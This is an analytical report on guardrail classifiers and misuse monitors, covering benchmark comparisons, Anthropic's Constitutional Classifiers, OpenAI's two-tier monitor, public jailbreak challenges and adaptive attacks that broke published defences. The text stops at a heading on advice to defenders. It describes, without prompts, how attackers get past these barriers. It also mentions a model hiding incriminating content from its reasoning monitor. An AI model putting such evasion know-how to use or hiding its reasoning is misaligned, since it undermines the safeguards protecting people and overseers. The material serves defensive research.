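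Reasoning can improve or worsen a guard's performance, depending on the policy. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 can run with or without reasoning, and *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) reports F1 for both modes. Reasoning raised the score from 0.86 to 0.89 on tax policies and from 0.72 to 0.83 on a scenario about games, but lowered it from 0.91 to 0.86 on general safety policies and from 0.86 to 0.73 on a scenario about film. A deployer would have to test both modes on its own policy. Alibaba's YuFeng-XGuard is a compromise. According to *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026), it gives its verdict in the first token and writes an explanation only on request.

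### What the benchmarks measure

Artificial Analysis ran its 2026 comparison of guard models in partnership with NVIDIA, which makes several of them, but says it did the analysis independently. Each guard classified 7,232 prompts from three public datasets. WildGuardTest mixes human-written and synthetic prompts, ToxicChat comes from real users of a chatbot, and XSTest includes harmless questions that contain alarming words. The main result is each guard's average F1 score across the three datasets.

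F1 scores are hard to compare across test sets because they depend on how common harm is in each one. A guard that catches 90% of harmful prompts and flags 5% of harmless ones would have an F1 of about 0.92 on XSTest, where 200 of the 450 prompts are unsafe. The same guard would score only about 0.70 on ToxicChat, where about 7% of prompts are toxic, because false positives make up far more of the prompts it flags. Its score would be even lower on a live service, where harm is much rarer. A deployer learns more from recall and false positive rates, which Artificial Analysis also publishes.

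Artificial Analysis tested only single requests and didn't score answers, so its comparison doesn't help in choosing an output classifier. The firm concludes that "there is no single best guardrail" and suggests that consumer chat products favour letting harmless messages through, while clinical tools and child-safety products favour catching harm.

The datasets are also old and public, so guards may have learned from them or from very similar prompts. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested for this with ten open guards. Of the 1,445 prompts, 1,300 came from published collections, and Young wrote the other 145, mostly harmful requests in the language of business, research or security work. The table gives the share of prompts that five of the guards classified correctly:

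| Guard | Published prompts | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% |

Young suggests that the guards may have overfitted to public benchmarks or seen the test prompts in training. But part of the drop comes from the different mix of prompts. The published set includes about 500 harmless prompts and the new set only 10, so a guard that lets nearly everything through scores much better on the published set.

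Llama Guard 3 is such a guard. Young's totals imply that it caught about 22% of the harmful prompts in the published set and between 19% and 27% of those in the new one, which is little or no drop. Qwen3Guard's detection rate still falls after the correction, from about 90% of the published harmful prompts to at most 36% of the new ones.

It is also debatable whether a guard should block some of the new prompts. One of the paper's examples asks what security mechanisms protect against social engineering (attacks that deceive people). A guard that allows this question hasn't obviously failed, and a customer-service guard that blocked it would be annoying. With only 145 new prompts, the margin of error is about 8 points either way. The result is a good reason to distrust a high benchmark score, but it is a weak basis for ranking the guards.

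Two of Young's other findings matter more for setting up a guard. ShieldGemma 2B's accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3% across seven prompt templates, while Qwen3Guard's varied by only one percentage point. Two guards also sometimes answered the user's request instead of classifying it. An automated check found this in 13.6% of responses from NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B and 11.1% from Granite Guardian 3.2. The harmful text would normally stay inside the barrier, which uses only the guard's verdict, but without a verdict, the barrier falls back on its rule for failures.

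Wang and colleagues measured delay, GPU memory and false positives as well as accuracy. They scaled each of five measurements between the worst and best results among the systems tested, then averaged the five into one score. Prompt Guard scored highest, although about 60% of attacks got past it. GuardReasoner, when it checked requests, came last of 13 configurations, although it lowered the attack success rate the most. It was slow and used the most memory, and delay and memory make up two fifths of the score. A company with spare GPUs would give those two measurements less weight and rank the guards quite differently.

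False positives also varied with the test. One version of SelfDefend, which uses a second language model to check requests, wrongly flagged 22.1% of harmless prompts chosen to look suspicious. The highest rate for any guard on ordinary instructions was 8.3%.

### General models against specialised guards

Instead of using a specialised guard, a deployer could ask a general-purpose model whether a prompt is harmful or benign. Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) tried this in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*. The title refers to the "bitter lesson" of AI research, that general methods with more computing power tend to beat specialised ones.

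Their benchmark, BELLS, has 990 plain prompts, divided equally into benign, borderline and harmful, and more than 5,000 jailbreak versions. These are some of the results, from early 2025:

| System | Plain harmful prompts caught | Harmful jailbreaks caught | Plain benign prompts flagged | BELLS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 86.6% | 86.8% | 1.5% | 0.926 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.6% | 89.6% | 6.2% | 0.890 |
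| NeMo Guardrails, using GPT-3.5 | 86.2% | 79.5% | 18.9% | 0.820 |
| Lakera Guard | 66.5% | 77.8% | 10.1% | 0.810 |
| LLM Guard | 0.2% | 79.9% | 0.0% | 0.700 |
| Prompt Guard | 4.9% | 54.5% | 0.6% | 0.646 |

(The paper's own ranking table has the headings of the two detection columns the wrong way round, as its breakdown by type of harm shows.)

All six general models in the study ranked above all five specialised systems. LLM Guard, an open-source scanner from ProtectAI, caught four fifths of the jailbreaks but almost none of the same kinds of question when they were asked plainly. Llama Guard 4, which the team tested only on plain questions, caught an average of about 63% of them across the 11 types of harm.

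This comparison is partly unfair, because the developers of LLM Guard's detector and Prompt Guard built them to recognise jailbreaks, so missing a plain harmful question isn't really a malfunction. In response, an accompanying post, *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, argues that a deployed filter has to handle every kind of misuse. That's a good reason not to rely on a jailbreak detector alone, but it doesn't show that specialised training is useless.

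The BELLS score also favours guards that rarely flag anything. It gives a quarter of the weight to each kind of detection and half to avoiding false positives, so a guard that never flagged anything would score 0.5. The score leaves out harmless questions in jailbreak form, although the team found that some specialised systems flag a jailbreak template even when the user only wants a hot chocolate recipe.

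The post also mentions a small trial in which three general models voted on 100 prompts, which raised detection from 90% for the best single model to 94%. That means three calls to large models for every message. (A model can also judge its own conversations, although several models in the study often answered questions that they had themselves classed as harmful.)

In the 2026 successor, *BELLS-O*, Waibl and colleagues found that Qwen3Guard caught 94.9% of harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones when moderating plain requests, taking 0.19 seconds per prompt. The best general model, OpenAI's open gpt-oss-120b, caught 93.5% in 0.72 seconds, and the difference in detection was not statistically significant. Checking 1,000 answers cost 95 cents with GPT-5.2, about 9 cents with Qwen3Guard processing them one at a time, and about 1 cent with Qwen3Guard processing them in batches.

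The general models were still ahead on jailbreaks. Lakera Guard caught the most, 95.3%, but it also flagged 81.9% of harmless requests written in jailbreak form. GPT-5.2 caught 90.5% and flagged 15.9% of the harmless requests. How much these false positives matter depends on who uses the product. A furniture shop could tolerate a guard that blocks every prompt in jailbreak form, because few customers would write a harmless question that way. In the 2025 study, Lakera Guard flagged 10.1% of plain benign prompts.

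Waibl and colleagues tested each specialised system only on its main job, so this part of the study compared general models with just five dedicated detectors. It doesn't show how a content guard such as Qwen3Guard would do on the same jailbreaks. For prompt injection, two dedicated detectors caught over 90% of attacks, while the best general model caught 69.2%. However, the researchers had asked the general models to look for harm, not injected instructions.

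The two BELLS studies are broadly compatible, since the later one tested stronger specialised guards and gave each a job it was built for. Its moderation prompts were also easy, because the researchers removed borderline cases. Qwen3Guard did best on those prompts but missed most of Young's new ones. A small specialised guard now looks like better value for a deployer whose risk is plainly worded harmful requests, but a general model is probably worth its extra time and cost if the requests are disguised.

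*BELLS-O* also nearly got one result wrong, and the likely cause should concern anyone who builds a test set with AI. In the first run, a small Mistral model scored 97%, far ahead of the other guards. A Mistral model had also written the synthetic prompts, and the researchers suspected that the guard was recognizing a related model's style. After they had those prompts paraphrased, the Mistral guard's score fell to 94%, while the other guards' scores barely changed.

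### Should deployers choose at all?

The best argument for letting deployers choose is that they know their product. A provider can't tell whether a question about medication comes from a nurse or a teenager, while a hospital that gives only its staff access has a fairly good idea. Deployers can also test an open guard on old conversations, look at what it flags and fix the policy before it affects any customer. And if every product relied on the same barrier, one working jailbreak would work on all of them.

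That last argument is weaker when attackers want dangerous general knowledge, because they can get it from whichever product has the weakest barrier. More variety among deployers makes a weakly guarded product easier to find. A deployer's guard can protect that deployer's customers and reputation, but it can't replace the provider's barrier against the most serious misuse. Open guards also let attackers practise in private on the exact guard model they will face.

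Deployers can easily end up with much less protection than they think they have. In Young's tests, Llama Guard 3 8B caught only 21.8% of harmful prompts, and a company that installed it because it trusted Meta might never find out. Using the wrong template lowered ShieldGemma's score by up to 20 points, and gpt-oss-safeguard needs OpenAI's message format to work correctly. A policy written at run time has usually not been tested at all. OpenAI and Mistral have tested their guards on their own policies, which is only indirect evidence of how well the guards will apply a deployer's policy.

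### Choosing a guard for a customer-service assistant

Suppose an online furniture shop wants its assistant to refuse abusive requests, keep customers' data private and never promise a refund outside the shop's terms. The shop is choosing between Shieldstral, which is small and fast, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which reasons before giving a verdict. In Mistral's tests, both averaged 84.9% F1 on general safety benchmarks, but gpt-oss-safeguard-20b scored about 3 points higher at following unfamiliar policies.

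Eisele's tutorial uses Shieldstral for almost this purpose, with one policy for public customer support and another for an internal security lab. The model's documentation recommends one policy question per call, so the shop could ask a single broad question about all its rules or make a separate call for each. Separate calls use more compute but let the shop see which rule a message broke.

In this hypothetical example, the shop gets 100,000 messages a day, and 200 of them break the policy. The fast guard catches 90% of those 200 and wrongly flags 1% of the other messages, while the slow guard catches 95% and wrongly flags 0.5%.

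| Setup | Violations caught | Harmless messages blocked | Messages that wait for the slow guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast guard alone | 180 | 998 | 0 |
| Slow guard alone | 190 | 499 | 100,000 |
| Slow guard rechecks the fast guard's flags | 170 to 180 | 0 to 499 | 1,178 |

The ranges in the last row depend on how much the two guards' mistakes overlap. Rechecking removes at least half of the false alarms and delays only about 1% of messages, but it can't recover violations the fast guard missed. To reduce those misses, the shop can lower the fast guard's threshold. If the fast guard then caught 97% of violations and flagged 4% of harmless messages, the slow guard would read about 4,200 messages, and together they would catch 184 to 190 violations.

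For most shops this is better than making every customer wait so that the guard can catch ten more violations a day, most of them probably rude or off-topic messages. The shop should set the fast guard's threshold using its own customers' messages, and have the slow guard check a random sample of unflagged messages overnight to see which violations the fast guard missed.

Refunds need different treatment if the assistant can pay money out itself. A mistaken payout does more harm than a few seconds of waiting, so the slow guard should check every payout before it goes out. If that guard times out, the payout should wait for a member of staff.

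## 2025: Classifiers become a condition of release

Deployers' own guards can't contain the most serious misuse, so the provider has to. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each decided that their newest models might help people without expert training to make biological or chemical weapons, though neither was sure. In its system card for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that browses the web and carries out tasks, OpenAI wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" of this and was taking a precaution. Both companies released their models behind barriers that they ran themselves, and published arguments that the barriers made release acceptable.

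### How Constitutional Classifiers work

Anthropic's barrier uses a method that Sharma, Tong and colleagues developed at the company and described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The method starts with what they call a constitution, a policy written in plain English. In an example from Anthropic's post announcing the work, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the constitution allows recipes for mustard but forbids recipes for mustard gas.

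The constitution for chemical weapons forbids help with acquiring, making or weaponising the most tightly restricted chemicals, and with getting around the controls on them. The much longer list of allowed content covers everyday chemistry, such as cleaning products and school experiments, and also harmful requests unrelated to chemistry, such as making a fake ID. The classifiers are meant to stop only chemical weapons, so they allow these other harmful requests and leave them to the protected model's own training.

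Most of the training data is synthetic:

1. A model trained to be helpful, but not to refuse, writes requests in every category of the constitution and then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model filters out any refusals.
2. The researchers vary these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them or putting them into known jailbreak formats, alone or in combination.
3. For the first version, a model also invented new attacks from descriptions of known ones.
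4. The researchers add a pool of ordinary harmless text and fine-tune the classifiers on the whole set.

This avoids the trouble OpenAI had in 2022 finding rare kinds of harm in real traffic. It also makes policy fairly easy to change, since the developer can edit the constitution and generate new data. The weakness is that the classifiers learn from examples of harm generated by a language model, and mostly from jailbreaks that somebody has already described.

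The allowed list mattered for security as well as convenience. Including data generated from it improved robustness by over 40%. A classifier that can't distinguish harmless chemistry from forbidden chemistry gives both high scores, so the developer has to raise the threshold to avoid blocking ordinary users, which lets more attacks through.

The input classifier blocks harmful requests. It also blocks attempts to agree on a code with the protected model, because the output classifier doesn't receive the request and might miss harmful content in a coded answer.

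The output classifier works while the answer streams. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the stream once the estimate exceeds a threshold. In training, the classifier minimises

L = λ · L_text + Σ L_label(y, pₖ)

Here y is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't, pₖ is the estimate after k tokens, and the sum runs over every position in the answer. L_label penalises estimates that are far from y, so the classifier learns to recognise a harmful answer from its opening. L_text is the usual loss for predicting the next token, which helps prevent overfitting, and λ is its weight.

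The system can't take back a decision to stop, so one high score is enough to cut off a harmless answer. During training, the researchers therefore gradually changed pₖ from the latest score to the highest score so far, so that the classifier is penalized for a single false alarm throughout the rest of the answer. A classifier that wrote its verdict as text was somewhat more accurate, but the token-by-token version was simpler to run on streamed output.

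Sharma and colleagues also found that classifiers worked best when they started from a model that had only learned to predict text. Models with chat training brought their own ideas of harm, which could conflict with the constitution. (Anthropic has since developed cheaper classifiers that read the whole exchange, as Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe.)

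### Two months of attacks on a prototype

Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype that prioritized robustness far above convenience. They built both classifiers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was also the protected model. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack the prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively took part. They knew how the system was designed and spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months trying to make it answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

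A language model graded each answer against a list of details that an unguarded model typically gave. An answer passed if it scored at least half the unguarded model's average. None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, though nine passed on more than six. When the researchers required the unguarded model's full level of detail, no report passed on more than five questions, and no participant passed on more than six, even with all of their reports combined.

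One reported attack seemed to succeed at first. The output classifier had flagged the answer as harmful, but a bug in the surrounding software let up to 128 more tokens reach the user afterwards.

The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. A system that refuses this much will stop many attacks without being especially good at recognising them, so the result is weak evidence about any barrier that customers would tolerate.

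Sharma and colleagues then measured how much each layer contributed, using a random tenth of the participants' prompts. These succeeded about 16% of the time on a model with no safety training and 14% on the ordinary model. Adding the input classifier cut this to 2%, and adding both classifiers cut it to 0.5%. The classifiers therefore reduced successful attacks more than the model's own training did. The 16% rate is strikingly low for a model that isn't trained to refuse anything, which the researchers attribute to participants changing the meaning of their questions to get past the classifiers. Some of the barrier's protection may therefore have come from making attackers ask for something less useful.

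The paper includes a simple model of what such partial success is worth. Suppose that making a weapon takes a series of steps, all of which must work. With full answers, each step works 95% of the time. With the barrier in place, the best participant's results suggest that the attacker gets a full answer 60% of the time and a half-detailed one, which works 50% of the time, in the other 40%. The average chance per step is then

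0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

The chance of success falls from about 8% to about two in a million for a 50-step project, but only from 60% to 7% for a ten-step one. The larger reduction also depends on the attacker not noticing a failed step and asking again, and the researchers admit that a real non-expert could probably recover from some errors.

### Automated tests of a cheaper version

Sharma and colleagues built the second version of the classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, and limited it to chemical weapons. They tested it with automatically generated jailbreaks that used techniques absent from the classifiers' training data, keeping only prompts that worked on a model without safety training. These jailbreaks succeeded against the newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them.

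The classifiers increased refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations, which wasn't statistically significant. The estimated compute cost rose by 23.7%. This estimate was based on API prices and on exchanges averaging about 19,300 tokens of input and 600 of output, so almost all the added cost came from reading the input.

For chemists, refusal rates are much higher than these averages. The model itself refused 3.6% of real users' chemistry questions, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. The classifiers' false positive rate was 26% on a set of graduate-level chemistry questions, compared with 1.5% on an easier set. Larger classifiers generally had fewer false positives at the same level of robustness. Covering more kinds of weapon also raises the false positive rate, which was about 1.7% on ordinary traffic when the researchers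 applied the improved method to the prototype's broader constitution.

An output classifier can also stop an answer too late. When the researchers cut blocked answers off where the classifier would have stopped them, 117 of about 10,000 attempts had already revealed harmful information. The test prompts were fixed in advance, and although some were designed to get around classifiers, an attacker who learns from each refusal would be a harder test.

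### The public challenge of February 2025

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet behind Constitutional Classifiers. Participants had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody succeeded on all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak and that another came close, and it paid the four a total of $55,000.

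The 339 participants who passed at least the first question spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge. Anthropic later estimated that the four who finished had each needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. Their answers were usually less detailed than an unguarded model's. On the seventh question, for instance, they averaged 4.2 points and the unguarded model 6.5, although they scored slightly higher than the model on the second. Some of the gap is probably because participants moved on as soon as they passed a question and had no reason to continue.

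Anthropic points out two ways the challenge was easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions. This feedback seems to have mattered a lot, since the successful participants needed at least 40 rounds of it on the sixth question. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it could have fixed them in production.

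But real attackers don't have a one-week deadline, and only one of them has to spend fifty hours finding a universal jailbreak. Anyone who gets a copy can use it with much less effort until the company fixes the barrier. The challenge and the prototype test used different classifiers, questions and pass marks, so comparing them can't establish whether robustness had fallen. Even so, the results show that thousands of hours without a universal jailbreak are a poor reason to expect that nobody will find one.

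Willison, the programmer who had doubted added layers in 2022, was disappointed that Anthropic had made a single universal jailbreak the goal. He thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal "concerning gaps". The prototype test did find such gaps, since more than 30 reports had passed on its easiest question and only four on its hardest. Whether those gaps matter depends on how many answers an attacker needs.

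### Anthropic's case for release

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a standard in its own policy. The standard applies when the company can't rule out that a model would significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain or use weapons of mass destruction. The public version of Anthropic's safeguards report omits sensitive details, but readers can still follow its argument.

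Anthropic assumes that a non-expert needs sustained help, so it worries most about universal jailbreaks that leave most of the model's ability intact. The classifiers make those hard to find. If someone finds one, the company expects to learn of it and repair the barrier before the attacker can use the jailbreak much.

Anthropic pays between $1,500 and $26,000 for reports of universal jailbreaks. It calculates that the top payment equals $520 an hour for a skilled person who needs 50 hours. It also hires firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks. The bounty competes with those markets, and Anthropic acknowledges that the programme could lose its value if jailbreaks are worth more to someone else.

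The evidence for fast repair comes from about 16,000 prompts written during the earlier red-teaming. Anthropic divided the prompts by date, had a language model write variations on the earlier half, and trained a classifier on them. On the later half, the attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. But the later attacks came from the same programme and may have resembled the earlier ones, so this is a fairly easy test. False positives on a set of hard biology questions also rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thinks more harmless biology examples would correct this, but without them a series of repairs could make the model steadily less useful to biologists.

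Before release, the new classifiers performed well against attacks that Anthropic already knew about. They blocked 99.7% of about 10,000 disguised versions of 25 harmful biology questions. They also blocked 98.3% of a set of successful attacks from the earlier bounty programme, compared with 93.1% for the previous system.

A small trial tested whether a working jailbreak would help a novice. Anthropic divided 24 people with scientific backgrounds, but no experience in biology, into three equal groups and asked them to plan how to acquire a dangerous virus. One group had only internet search, one had a model without safeguards, and one had the protected model with a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak. The group with the unguarded model did significantly better than the other two, which performed about the same.

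This is more relevant than a count of blocked prompts because it measures what the attacker ends up with. But the trial had only eight people per group and covered a single jailbreak. Anthropic warns against assuming that all jailbreaks weaken the model this much.

### OpenAI's two-tier monitor

Two months later, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent behind a cascade that checks all of its traffic, including the user's messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and the final answer. A fast topic classifier passes anything related to biology to a second model, which reasons about whether the content is dangerous and sorts it into a taxonomy. The cascade blocks help with weaponisation and detailed help with work that could produce a dangerous organism, but allows general scientific explanations.

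OpenAI reported these results:

| Tier | Recall | Precision | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | 96.0% | 73.7% | Examples resembling ordinary traffic |
| Reasoning monitor | 83.8% | 64.7% | Deliberately difficult biology examples |

About a quarter of what the topic classifier passes on isn't about biology, which only wastes some computing time. Its misses are more serious, because the 4% of biology content it fails to flag never reaches the reasoning monitor. If both recall figures applied to the same exchanges, the cascade would catch 0.96 × 0.838, or about 80%, of the dangerous ones. The real figure could be well above that, because the reasoning monitor's test included jailbreaks that had got past an earlier version, and the monitor should do better on plain requests. It could also be well below that, because a good disguise could make the topic classifier miss far more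 than 4%.

The protected model also refuses many requests before the monitor has to act. Without any other safeguard, the agent model gave a safe answer 87.9% of the time on difficult prompts from biologists trying to break it.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, still found seven universal attacks over four rounds of testing, and OpenAI patched them all. The institute could read the policy and the monitor's reasoning, which gave it a large advantage over an ordinary attacker. FAR.AI, a safety research group, found three partial weaknesses in 40 hours. It thought the agent resisted biological jailbreaks better than comparable models, but warned that the heavy reliance on monitoring could create a single point of failure.

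OpenAI used the same monitors for GPT-5 in August 2025 and did not test their recall again. That saved work, but a different protected model can produce different answers under attack, and the old recall figures don't cover those. Several groups did attack the new model, as OpenAI reports in its system card:

| Attackers | Effort | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| 19 specialists with biology doctorates | About 380 hours | 46 reported jailbreaks, 3 of them with practically useful information, which the monitor would have blocked |
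| Participants in a contest run by the security company Gray Swan | 28,367 attempts | 277 successes; of 60 that OpenAI checked, the monitor would have blocked 58, and the other 2 were grading errors |
| FAR.AI | 80 hours | A possible way past the monitor, with much worse answers |
| UK AI Security Institute | Not stated | One jailbreak that got past every layer |

OpenAI was still patching the institute's jailbreak when it published the card, but argued that anyone developing such an attack would set off many flags and lose their account. Some evidence supports this. When OpenAI ran two days of red-teaming traffic from ChatGPT agent through its enforcement process, every active tester ended up in the queue for human review, and staff banned their accounts. But someone who buys a finished jailbreak would set off fewer flags.

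GPT-5 was also the first model at this risk level that OpenAI offered to developers through its API, where a dangerous request may come from a developer's customer. OpenAI added a field that lets developers identify individual users, so it can block one person without cutting off the developer's whole product. If OpenAI has already flagged a user, it may hold back answers to that user until the monitor has checked them.

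### The same layers in late 2026

Both companies now apply this approach to hacking as well as weapons. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes GPT-5.4 Thinking as the company's first general-purpose model with safeguards for high cybersecurity capability. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, reached the next level, which OpenAI calls "Critical".

OpenAI's Astra card still describes classifiers as a layer on top of the model's own refusals. OpenAI has also trained Astra to refuse more when a user is flagged as potentially high risk, so a flag can now change Astra's behaviour instead of only blocking an answer. A separate system monitors Astra itself for misbehaviour whenever the model uses tools.

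The card reports that Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and less likely to include incriminating information there. This may make monitors less effective. FAR.AI had praised OpenAI's 2025 system for reading the protected model's reasoning as well as its final answer, since the reasoning can reveal what the model intends. OpenAI's tests concerned the model's own misbehaviour, so they don't show how well a monitor would detect a user's dangerous biology request.

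Anthropic's newer releases depend on the barrier even more directly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 presents them as one model with two levels of safeguards. Fable, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that stop it from doing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. When Anthropic launched the first Fable model in June 2026, it described the model's safeguards as "robust enough for a general release". OpenAI relied less on its barrier for Astra, since it planned to limit the most advanced cybersecurity capabilities to selected testers at first.

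### From barrier to release

Anthropic and OpenAI make different claims about their barriers. Anthropic aimed to put significant obstacles in an attacker's way. OpenAI stated that, with its safeguards in place, "users cannot cause severe harm via the pathways described in our threat model", but later in the same card it accepted that someone might discover a new universal jailbreak after release. OpenAI's tests support the weaker claim much better than the stronger one.

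The evidence is best on robustness. Before these barriers, universal jailbreaks for most models were easy to find and widely available, while finding one that worked against Anthropic's barriers took skilled people dozens of hours. That should stop most people who would otherwise have copied a prompt from the internet, but it won't stop every skilled and patient attacker, so the case for release also depends on what happens after an attack succeeds.

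Gaps in a classifier's coverage are more serious than weaknesses in its robustness. A classifier that catches 99% of attacks gives no protection on traffic it doesn't check, and an attacker who finds such traffic doesn't need to jailbreak the classifier. In 2025, Anthropic said that an outage that disabled its output classifiers and let harmful answers through would be worse than a period with a public universal jailbreak. It expected such events to be rare, though in 2026 it had to deal with traffic on which its classifiers had not run. Exemptions for trusted customers are deliberate gaps, and their safety depends on the vetting and on the customers' own security.

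Anthropic built its classifiers around the weapons that it and its advisers considered most likely, and says that protection is weaker for other approaches. Blocking everything related to biology would cover more, but it would make the model useless to biologists.

The value of quick repair is easier to calculate. Suppose a new public jailbreak appears every 50 days and the company takes five days to notice and fix it. A working jailbreak is then available 10% of the time, the low end of Anthropic's estimate of 10% to 20%. Halving the repair time would halve this exposure, as would halving how often jailbreaks appear. The calculation leaves out private jailbreaks, because the company can't start fixing a jailbreak it hasn't noticed.

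Even 10% is a lot if the attacker can wait. A 90-day project would include about nine days with a working public jailbreak, and a person can ask dozens of questions in one day. Anthropic's estimate is reassuring only if the attacker needs advice as the work proceeds, for example when an experiment fails, and can't save the questions for a day when a jailbreak works.

Both companies therefore depend heavily on the assumption that dangerous projects need sustained help. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, views this reasoning favourably because weeks or months of questions give a company time to detect the user and intervene. OpenAI's test with novices doesn't settle whether the assumption is right. Participants took one-hour quizzes about creating two biological agents, with and without ChatGPT agent. With it, average scores rose from 44.7%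 to 50.5% on one quiz and fell from 37.8% to 36.9% on the other. The study could detect only a large effect, and an hour with the model is very different from the months of persistent use in OpenAI's threat model.

With better models, users may also need to ask fewer questions. When virologists from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested ChatGPT agent without its safety training, they found that it could handle background research, experimental design and practical advice in a single interaction more effectively than earlier models. Anthropic had conceded that a non-expert might get a useful plan in a short time and then carry it out without the model. If that becomes common, a jailbreak that works for one afternoon could be enough, because the user would still have the plan even if the developer quickly fixed the jailbreak or later banned them.

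## 2025 and 2026: Tests by attackers who adapt to the barrier

If one afternoon with a working jailbreak can be enough, the difficulty of finding one matters a great deal. Most published tests of barriers don't measure this. The usual test runs known jailbreak prompts against the barrier and measures the share that succeed. People wrote those prompts to beat earlier systems, so the test leaves out adaptive attacks, which attackers develop against the specific barrier they want to get past.

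The average attack success rate over a list of jailbreaks is also misleading. Suppose a barrier blocks 99 of the 100 jailbreaks on a public list, for a success rate of 1%. An attacker can download the same list, try every prompt, and keep the one that works. If that one is a universal jailbreak, the attacker now succeeds nearly every time. Wang and colleagues' tests found a similar gap for GuardReasoner, which blocked every public prompt but gave no useful protection against an attacker that adapted.

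Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Attacker Moves Second* that researchers who study image classifiers learned this lesson years ago. Defences from top conferences kept failing against variants of simple, known attacks, until the field came to expect a new attack designed for each new defence. Nasr and colleagues, who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, think that tests of language-model defences are now worse than tests of image classifiers were a decade ago. With images, a standard algorithm that needed little compute broke most defences, so running it was a reasonable test. The standard algorithms for attacking language models are slow and unreliable, and skilled people regularly outperform them, so surviving one is weak evidence that a defence is secure.

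Fixed lists of attacks are useful for checking that old repairs still work. To check this on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reran the jailbreaks from its earlier testing periods. It also did new red-teaming.

### What an adaptive test has to specify

"Nobody broke it" means little unless the testers explain what the attackers had to work with.

How well an attack works depends heavily on what the attackers know. At one extreme, they have the model's weights and can compute how each change to a prompt affects the result; at the other, they see only the final text. Security researchers traditionally assume that attackers know how a system is designed, because designs leak. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had access to more than the design when it tested GPT-5.6 in the summer of 2026. According to OpenAI's system card, AISI could read the exact wording of the policy and the monitor's reasoning, and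 it saw the classifiers' labels in real time.

Even an attacker who knows nothing about the barrier's design learns from a refusal that the attempt failed. If the refusal also reveals which component blocked the attempt, the attacker knows what to work on next.

A test should limit the number of attempts, or at least count them. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a large computing budget because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all, not how hard that was. They argue that nobody should call a defence secure if a cluster of GPUs can defeat it in 24 hours. That standard is sensible for a claim of security, but it is less useful to a company like Anthropic, which only claims to put significant obstacles in the way and needs to know whether breaking its barrier takes an hour or a month.

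Finally, researchers should state whether attackers in their tests can lose their accounts. Academic tests almost never include bans, which can make an attack look more practical than it is. An attack that needs a hundred thousand blocked attempts is easy to run against a model on the attacker's own computer, but it may be close to impossible against a commercial service that closes accounts after repeated flags.

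### Two studies that broke the defences they tested

*STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) tested an input classifier and an output classifier around Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba. The strongest standard attack tested never got past the best version of this barrier on a set of unambiguously harmful questions, but an attack aimed at the barrier itself succeeded on 71% of them.

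The test conditions favoured the defender in some ways. McKenzie and colleagues set the classifiers' thresholds so that the barrier refused 15% of harmless requests, far more than would be acceptable in most products, and they counted an answer as a success only if a grader rated it maximally harmful. However, the 71% result came from the best of four versions of the attack. Developing the attack took 507 H100 GPU-hours, which would cost about $1,500 at $3 an hour.

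The team developed a second version of the attack on a different barrier and then transferred it to the target, where it succeeded 33% of the time and took only 15 GPU-hours. An outsider would probably succeed a little less often, because the team saved time by testing candidates on the target's individual components to choose the best ones. The team argues that an attacker could choose them without this access.

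The best classifiers in the study used Gemma 2, a general-purpose Google model, with a few labelled examples in its prompt. Surprisingly, they did better than ShieldGemma, the guard model Google made by fine-tuning the same base model. Most barriers built from existing open guards did worse on the unambiguously harmful questions than on a broader set of harmful ones, the opposite of what a deployer would want.

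Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences and broke all of them, most with attack success rates above 90%, although the original papers had reported rates near zero for the majority. Two of the defences let through as few as 1% of the attacks in a fixed benchmark but more than 95% of the adaptive attacks.

Three of those 12 defences change the protected model's prompt and three change its training. These six are not guard models, so their failure is only indirect evidence about barriers. The study is much stronger evidence about testing. Most of the 12 defences went from nearly perfect to nearly useless when attackers adapted to them, so a near-zero attack success rate against a fixed list of attacks should count for very little.

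### Advice to defenders

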